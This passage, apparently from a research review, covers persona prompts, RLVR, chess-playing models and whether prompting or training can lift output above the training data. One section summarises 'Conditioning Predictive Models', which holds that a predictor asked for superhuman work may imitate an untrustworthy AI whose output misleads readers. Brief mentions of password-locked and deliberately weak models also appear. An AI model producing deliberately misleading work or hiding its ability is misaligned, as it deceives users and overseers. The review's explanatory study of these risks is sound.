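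Other evidence on size is mixed. In the *PerMix-RLVR* tests, accuracy on competition mathematics varied less across personas in larger Llama and Gemma models than in smaller ones. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that size had no significant effect on robustness to names and colours. They also found that the tailored expert personas helped larger models more, perhaps because those models can use the information in a precise label better.

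Changing a model's internal state can also help one model and badly damage another. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, defined eight reasoning personas, including a planner, an explorer and a verifier. They gave models prompts that encouraged or discouraged each role, and used the average difference between the resulting internal states as that persona's direction. The activity of these directions during an answer helped predict whether it would be right. But random directions predicted correctness about as well, so the signal probably wasn't specific to the personas.

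The researchers then strengthened or weakened particular personas at particular points in the reasoning, choosing the ones that had best predicted correctness. On a sample of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy rose by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 points for three models but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% for Phi-4-reasoning.

### Post-training as a filter on styles

A model's post-training may determine how much a persona can affect it. *PerMix-RLVR* defines a persona stability score, a model's accuracy with its worst persona divided by its accuracy with its best. A score of 1 means every persona does equally well. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.93 on the competition problems, and Qwen3-32B, which had more training with verifiable rewards, scored 0.97.

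The researchers explain this with a simple model of RLVR. A persona makes some styles of response more likely, such as careful working or a child's guess, and each style has its own chance of reaching the right answer. RLVR rewards only the answer, but styles that succeed more often are rewarded more often, so they become more common. Styles that rarely work become less common, even when the persona calls for them.

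The accuracy after training follows from one assumption. RLVR balances two aims: earning reward and staying close to the original model. Let b be the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original. The best compromise multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/b), leaves the wrong ones alone, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If m is the accuracy with some persona before training, then the accuracy afterwards is

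e^(1/b) m / (e^(1/b) m + 1 − m)

With b = 0.5, e^(1/b) is about 7.4. Training then raises one persona's accuracy from 40% to 83% and another's from 20% to 65%. The worse persona's accuracy goes from half of the better one's to 78% of it. A smaller penalty closes the gap further, as long as each persona had some chance of success before training.

The formula assumes that the training prompts include the personas and that training reaches the best compromise exactly. Ordinary RLVR uses prompts without personas, so a persona added later may call for a style that the model rarely used in training. Training may then not have filtered out the bad responses in that style.

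In a controlled test, the researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school arithmetic in several ways. The table shows their accuracy on the 500 competition problems across the 16 test personas, which differed from the personas used in training.

| Further training | Worst persona | Best persona | Average | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 0.619 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 0.805 |
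| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 0.675 |
| RLVR with personas in the prompt | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 0.818 |

Plain RLVR improved stability only a little, and it lowered stability from 0.741 to 0.721 on easy programming problems, which were unlike the training data. Supervised fine-tuning improved stability much more, but mostly by lowering the best scores. A model that does equally badly with every persona would get a perfect stability score, so the score means little without the model's accuracy.

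RLVR with personas did much better, as the formula suggests. But few developers are known to train this way, and Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides RLVR. The results for this 8-billion-parameter model don't show that every model trained with RLVR will be unaffected by personas.

Training that makes a model's accuracy more stable may also make it worse at playing a persona. When Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B were asked to solve the competition problems as a kindergartener, a judge model rated Llama's response as more like a kindergartener's in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen's in 33.0%, with ties in the rest. This doesn't matter to a user who wants correct mathematics, but people also use personas for fiction, teaching and practice conversations.

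### Newer commercial models

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They took real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role and a task, such as writing a hospital guideline as a cardiologist. They rewrote each request with and without the role and added the same strict rules, such as a ban on commas, to both versions. Another model then played the user for three to five turns.

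A judge model checked each response against a list of requirements that the researchers wrote from the version without the role. Software checked the strict rules. The table shows the change from adding a role, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable output | Correct facts | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
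| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | +0.5 | −30.1 |

Ji and colleagues report that the gains in depth and usable output remained after controlling for length, which rules out the simplest form of judge bias, a preference for longer answers. The judge didn't look anything up, so its scores for factual correctness are unverified. The tasks also came from users who had thought a role was worth adding, which probably skews the results in favour of roles.

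Personas made all eight models worse at following strict rules, which is the most consistent result. A plausible reason is that a role brings its own conventions. A cardiologist's guideline, for example, has a usual layout and uses many commas, which can conflict with the user's rules. Chen, Wang and colleagues found the opposite on a similar test, but they changed neurons instead of using a role prompt. Hu and colleagues' view that personas strengthen whatever post-training taught doesn't fit the drop in rule-following well, because following a user's instructions is one of the main things post-training teaches.

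Ji and colleagues also report that roles led models to invent more specific details, such as references, but their averages offer little support for this. The average score for avoiding unsupported details changed by less than 2.5 points for every model, and it rose slightly for GPT-5.4.

Xiao and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in the older GPT-4o mini, whose answers gained depth but lost clarity. The results for newer models therefore suggest that personas change the kind of answer, which helps some readers who want specialist detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing, perhaps because its ordinary answers already resembled the ones it gave as an expert.

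### A study that could settle the matter

A decisive study would ask many models the same questions with known answers, and would separately test the elements that most persona prompts combine. Each comparison below changes one of these elements.

| Prompts to compare | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|
| Plain question; question with a neutral sentence | Extra text matters |
| Neutral sentence; expert in an unrelated field | Having any role matters |
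| Expert in an unrelated field; expert in the right field | Relevant expertise matters |
| Expert in the right field; beginner in that field | The model follows the level of skill described |

The researchers would run every prompt in two ways, once with the model writing out its reasoning and once with only an answer. If role-play helps only by prompting a model to write out its reasoning, its benefit should disappear when prompts with and without a persona are both run the same way. A fixed answer format and a manual check of any response that the software can't read would remove the spurious gains and losses that Khan and colleagues' scores seem to contain. The researchers would also have to choose the wording of each persona using questions that aren't in the test.

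Most researchers have underestimated how many questions they need to detect a persona's effect. In Kim and colleagues' AQuA comparison, the persona changed whether the answer was right on about 30% of questions. At that rate, a test would need roughly 23,000 questions to reliably detect a one-point difference in accuracy, and AQuA's 254 questions could detect only a difference of at least nine or ten points. Newer models seem to change their answers less often. If only 11% of outcomes changed, as with Gemini in the test of developer descriptions, about 8,600 questions would be enough to detect a one-point difference. Researchers should also ask each question twice without a persona to measure how many answers change anyway.

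Researchers could test the role of post-training by comparing versions of one model saved after each stage. Lambert and colleagues' Tülu 3 would suit this because its last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If RLVR acts as a filter, the gap between the expert and beginner personas should narrow at that stage, mainly because the beginner improves.

Open-ended work would need a separate test. Specialists could score answers of similar length without knowing which prompt produced them, rating factual errors separately from depth, clarity and how well each answer followed the user's instructions. If a persona helped a doctor but confused a patient, these ratings would show the trade-off, whereas an overall score would show no effect.

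## How far a prompt can lift output above the average of the training data

Someone who rewrites a prompt to get better work from a model may be after any of three results, which differ greatly in difficulty:

- **Recovery.** The model does as well as it would have done without the bad material in its context.
- **Matching the best.** The model works at the level of the most skilled authors in its training data instead of the average one.
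- **Going beyond.** The model does better than every author in the data.

Deleting the buggy functions from a Codex prompt restores the performance lost to them. Expert personas are meant to make output match the best of the training data, but they added little in most of the persona studies. Exceeding the best is harder still, and the example of careful and careless authors shows why.

### A ceiling at the best author

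In that illustration, three clean functions in the prompt lowered the chance of a bug from 25% to 12%, and ten would lower it to 10.01%. No number of clean functions can take it below the careful authors' own rate of 10%, because the prediction mixes that rate with the careless authors' 60%:

P(bug) = w × 0.10 + (1 − w) × 0.60

where w is the probability that the author is careful. The context changes only w, which can't be more than 1.

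Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Transcendence*, a term they use for a model outperforming the best of the people who produced its training data. If each person is equally likely to have written any given item, and the model learns the resulting mixture exactly, its expected score is the average of the people's scores, which can't exceed the highest of them.

The ceiling depends on the assumption that a prompt changes which author the model imitates, and that the model then reproduces that author's habits, including the mistakes, as often as the author would. A method can therefore get past the ceiling by favouring good work directly, whoever would have written it, or by making the model drop the rarer habits.

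The condition that every author is equally likely to have written each item also matters. Suppose a chemist answers 90% of chemistry questions and 50% of history questions correctly, and a historian does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. But people mostly write about what they know. If the chemist wrote 80% of the chemistry answers in the training data and the historian wrote 80% of the history answers, a model that imitates the mixture gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% in both subjects. That is higher than either person's overall score, but lower than the chemist's score in chemistry. Zhang and colleagues leave such cases to later work but say they might allow transcendence. So a model can easily know more than any one person, because the ceiling applies only to each question separately.

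### Recovering skill in chess

Chess is useful for testing these ideas because players' ratings, calculated from their results, measure skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models were not given the rules or a picture of the board. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

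Predicting a player's moves well requires some estimate of the player's skill, and the models appeared to make one. Karvonen trained a simple classifier to tell from the larger model's internal state whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The classifier was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of classifier on an untrained network.

Karvonen then tried to change how well the models played by adding a "skill" direction to their internal state during play, or subtracting it. This direction was the average internal state over 2,000 games by strong players minus the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The models played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, rated about 1300. Some games began normally and others began with 20 random moves. The table shows the percentage of points won, with a draw counting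 as half a win.

| Model and start | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Random opening moves lowered the larger model's score by 53 points, and adding the skill direction restored 26 of them, or about half. For the smaller model it restored slightly less than half. This fits the view that a model matches the quality of its context, since random moves look like a beginner's play. The classifier put 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings in the low-skill group, but this is weak evidence because it had only two categories and was trained on ordinary games. The recovery is stronger evidence, because the skill direction raised the score even though it also came from ordinary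 games and contained nothing about random openings.

Random moves also lead to positions unlike those in the training data, which may explain much of the lost performance that the skill direction didn't restore. If so, the models were both imitating weak players and struggling with unfamiliar positions. Karvonen tried several strengths and layers and reported the best result, but luck could account for only a point or so over 5,000 games.

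In games from the normal starting position, adding skill raised scores by only 2.7 and 5.2 points, while subtracting it lowered them by 58 and 44. Karvonen suggests that the players in the training games, whose average rating was 1690, were already better than the models. A model that can't play at the 1690 level it was trained to imitate gains little from being pushed towards 2000. Expert personas probably have the same limit.

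In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a chess model when it plays below its ability. The model, Maia-2, predicts human moves and takes the players' rating bands as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which it made a serious mistake at the lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones. On these positions, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time at settings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time at 1800–1999.

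Maia-2's internal state seemed to hold about as much chess knowledge at the lowest setting as at the highest. Jiao and colleagues trained classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from that state, and the classifiers were right about 96% of the time at every setting. Retraining only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move and holds 8.2% of the parameters, raised move accuracy at the lowest setting to 82.8%. Without retraining, strengthening internal features linked to the relevant concept raised it to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%.

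The experiment's design partly explains the size of the recovery. Jiao and colleagues retrained the layer on the right answers, and every position was one the model could already solve at a high setting. They also trained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers lost much of their advantage on positions that involved other concepts. The experiment therefore shows that the model still had the information needed for the better move at the low setting, much as fine-tuning recovered the abilities of password-locked models, but it doesn't show that the weak model contained all the abilities of a strong player.

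Maia-2's rating input works like the quality labels that Chen and colleagues proposed for code, because its training data paired each rating with moves by players who had it. But the highest setting covers players rated 2000 and above, so even a perfect label of this kind can raise the model's play only to those players' level.

### Beating every player in the data

Zhang and colleagues show that lowering the temperature can remove the ceiling. For example, three players of equal skill might face the same three positions and each go wrong on a different one. A model trained on all three players cannot tell them apart.

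| Position | Ann | Ben | Cara | Model at temperature 1 | Model near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | right 67% of the time | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right 67% of the time | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | right 67% of the time | right |
| Score | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the model copies the wrong player a third of the time, so it does no better than any of them. At a temperature near zero, it always makes the most common move, which is in effect a majority vote among the players. At a temperature of 0.2, it would already be right 97% of the time.

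The vote can succeed even if every voter is usually wrong. Suppose two players each choose the best move 45% of the time and otherwise make a blunder, but each makes a different one. Each player's most common move is then a blunder. When their choices are averaged, the best move gets 45% and each blunder gets 27.5%, so a model at a low temperature almost always plays the best move.

A model trained on a single poor player can outperform that player if the player's mistakes are random. In one of Zhang and colleagues' proofs, the player sometimes knows the best move and otherwise picks at random. If there are ten possible moves and the player picks at random 90% of the time, the best move comes up 19% of the time and each of the others 9%. A model that imitates the player exactly would have the same success rate, but near temperature zero it would almost always choose the best move.

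To test this on real games, they trained 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, and estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish. Near temperature zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. For the first model, that is about 500 points above anyone in its training data, a gap at which the stronger player is expected to score about 95% of the points. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't play above 1500.

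Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games played by the model capped at 1000, the lowest temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. The model chose the engine's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This is consistent with the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

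Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 failed because the players in its training data were too similar. In common positions, players under the higher caps chose from a narrower range of moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated one who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way.

Model size is another possible explanation. Karvonen's larger model also had 50 million parameters and learned from games with an average rating of 1690. Its 69.6% result against a 1300-rated opponent corresponds to a rating of about 1440. The comparison is rough because the two studies' rating scales aren't identical. Still, a model this small that can't see the board may be unable to play much above 1500, however strong the players it learns from. Training a larger model on the same capped games would help settle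 this.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting removes only the mistakes that most players don't make. Suppose the example also included two harder positions, each with a trap that catches Ben and Cara but not Ann. Ann would get four of the five positions right, or 80%. The vote would get the first three right but fall into both traps, so it would score 60%. At a temperature of 1 the model would avoid each trap a third of the time, but at a temperature near zero it never would.

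People share many of their errors. TruthfulQA asks questions whose most common answer is wrong, so a majority vote of the internet would get them wrong. Low temperature therefore helps most with occasional slips and least with common misconceptions. The hardest problems in a field are often hard because nearly everyone makes the same wrong assumption about them.

Text poses a further difficulty because a chess move is a single choice, while a program contains hundreds of tokens and may have many correct versions. A low temperature picks the most common token at each step, which doesn't necessarily produce the most common program or answer. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but they did not compare the answers with the abilities of the people who wrote the training text. They also say their results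 are evidence only of removing errors, not of models finding solutions that a human expert couldn't.

### Asking for better work than the data contains

Reinforcement learning researchers have tried something similar to asking a model for work better than anyone has done. Working with simulated robots and simple mazes, they label each recorded attempt with its score, train a model to imitate the attempts given their scores, and then ask it for a high score. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, reported that a model trained this way could generalise to larger scores.

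Later work is less encouraging. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) explains that if the requested score appears in the data, the model does no better than the best recorded attempt. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if the requested score is far above any in the data, the training objective doesn't constrain what the model will do.

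*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) tested such requests on two sets of maze recordings. In both sets, no single attempt covered the whole route to the goal, so a model had to join the first part of one attempt to the second part of another. A simple model succeeded on the easier set, but mainly because it followed the usual route until it reached a place from which other attempts had found the goal, not because of the high request. It failed on the harder set, which included recordings that led the wrong way from the start. The Decision Transformer, which reads the whole history as a language model does, failed even on the easier set. A request for excellence doesn't teach a model to combine the best parts of several people's work.

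A language model can misread a request for exceptional work in more ways, because text contains more than records of attempts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what would appear in its training data. On this account, a prompt is an observation, and the model continues it according to the most likely explanation for a document that starts this way. That explanation is rarely that the document is a work of genius.

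Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model's text began by saying that, unfortunately, no single solution exists. This is a good prediction, since a real article with that title would probably say something similar. When they presented the title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model produced text that claimed to present a full solution. That text offered only generalities, and the researchers note that they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

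It is hard to specify a breakthrough in a prompt. Suppose that one in 10,000 documents that announce a proof of a famous conjecture contains a valid proof. Adding a detail that appears 100 times as often with valid proofs as with invalid ones, such as an endorsement by a specialist, raises the probability of a valid proof only to about 1%. A detail that appears 1,000 times as often raises it to about 9%. Few details are that informative, because cranks and novelists can invent endorsements too. Even if the model predicts that a valid proof comes next, it must also be able to write one.

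Hubinger and colleagues discuss several things that a predictor might produce instead of good work:

- **Fiction or parody.** A "definitive textbook" on an unsolved problem could be an April Fools' joke. A paper dated 2050 could be a story by someone living today, and the GPT-3.5 models they tested often judged news articles with future dates to be inauthentic.
- **A longer prompt.** If an observation is too unlikely to be real, the best explanation may be that someone is prompting a language model. The most likely next text is then more of that person's instructions.
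- **The work of another AI.** In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players. By 2022, it would almost certainly have come from a computer.

The main concern in "Conditioning Predictive Models" is that a model may predict the output of another AI. If a prompt asks for work that no human could do, a good predictor should conclude that an AI did it and write what that AI would write. That AI might be untrustworthy, and its work might be designed to mislead readers. The paper argues that this could be dangerous even if the model is far less capable than the AI it predicts, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a person doing their best to act like a hostile superintelligence.

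They consider labelling training text with its source and date, so that a prompt could ask for a document from a reliable site. They also suggest asking for less capable output. A careful prompt might safely get work at the level of the best people, or of a large group working together, but they think conditioning can't safely get anything beyond what any conceivable human society could produce. In practice, one could try increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the output no longer improves, because more ambitious prompts would add risk without improving quality.

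These arguments concern an idealised predictor and are supported by a few informal samples from a 2022 model. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how well the account describes models trained with human ratings. Current assistants have learned to answer a request instead of guessing where the document came from, so they are less likely to reply with a parody or a longer prompt. They may still write text that looks like a solution, as GPT-3.5 did with the ARC report.

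### What each method can add

The main ways of improving a model's output differ in how far they can take it.

| Method | How it works | How far it can go | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations | Make skilled authors more likely | The best authors on that task | The model must be able to recognise the skill |
| Quality labels in training | Tell the model what standard of work to predict | The best authors, or beyond if the labels describe the work itself | Someone has to label the data accurately |
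| Low temperature | Drops the less common choices | Beyond every author | Makes shared errors more certain |
| Sampling and selecting | Keeps the best of many attempts | Beyond every author | Needs a reliable check or vote, and some chance of success |
| Fine-tuning | Changes the weights to imitate chosen examples | The level of the examples, or beyond if they are the model's own successes | Needs good examples |
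| Reward training | Makes successful answers more common, over many rounds | Beyond every author | The reward must measure what people want |

A quality label can help a model outperform the authors it learned from only to the extent that the model can tell good work from bad. Suppose developers marked every correct function in the invented training data as correct. If a model could detect only what sort of author tends to earn the mark, asking for marked code would lower its bug rate from 25% to 18%, the same as including one clean function in the prompt. If it could also tell which functions deserve the mark, it could in principle write code with no bugs, although even the best authors have bugs in 10% of their functions.

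Sampling several attempts and selecting one moves that judgement outside the model. If each attempt has a 25% chance of a bug, five independent attempts will all be faulty about once in a thousand times. With tests that catch every bug, selecting from five attempts at the average author's standard would therefore fail about a hundredth as often as the careful author. Real attempts are less independent than this, because the same model tends to repeat its errors. If no tests exist, the software can use self-consistency, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as sampling several chains of reasoning and keeping the most common final answer. Unlike a low temperature, this method compares answers instead of tokens, so correct solutions can be worded differently. Like a low temperature, it fails when the most common answer is wrong.

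Ordinary fine-tuning still trains a model to imitate. According to *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the quality of the demonstrations sets a ceiling unless there is a reward or another correcting signal. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) reports a partial exception, a method that learned from demonstrators who were all very unskilled and came close to a model trained only on optimal demonstrations, though its guarantees hold only under explicit conditions. Another partial exception, the method in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), beat its demonstrators partly because it also rewarded exploring new situations, which happened to suit the tasks. An extra objective helps only if it favors the same behavior as the real one.

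Developers can also fine-tune a model on its own successful answers. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that imitating successes exactly can never make a model worse, and gives a formula for how much a single choice gains:

relative improvement = (standard deviation of success rates / average success rate)²

Suppose a model starts a problem in one of two ways, equally often, and succeeds 20% of the time with one and 80% with the other. Its average is 50% and the standard deviation is 30 points, so the relative improvement is (30/50)², or 36%, and the success rate rises to 68%. A second round would bring it to about 76%. In Russo's own example, the two starts succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the average rises only from 50% to 50.005%. The method is cautious because it makes only as large a change as the differences between past attempts justify. Raising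 the standard for success can speed it up, but Russo warns that the raised standard may no longer match the real goal.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats this kind of selection on a large scale, and researchers dispute whether it gives a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after such training, mostly on mathematics. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but the original models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This suggests the training made the models better at choosing among answers they could already produce, but somewhat reduced the variety of their answers.

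In reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning, which become more likely with hundreds of attempts. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the training builds new abilities by making a model reliable at small steps and combining them into chains of reasoning that the original model lacked.

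Some of this dispute is about what counts as a new ability. If a problem needs ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If reward training raises that rate to 90% per step, the model will solve it 35% of the time. The ability existed before reward training in the sense that the right answer had some chance of appearing, but no prompt or practical number of samples would have produced it. A prompt can change which of a model's learned behaviors appear, whereas reward training can strengthen every step at once, including steps that no author in the data performed reliably.

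An imitator is predictable partly because it does only what one of its demonstrators might have done in the same situation. Once selection or reward leads it to produce work that none of them would have, their behaviour is no longer evidence of how it will behave, and any flaw in the selection check or the reward can affect the result.
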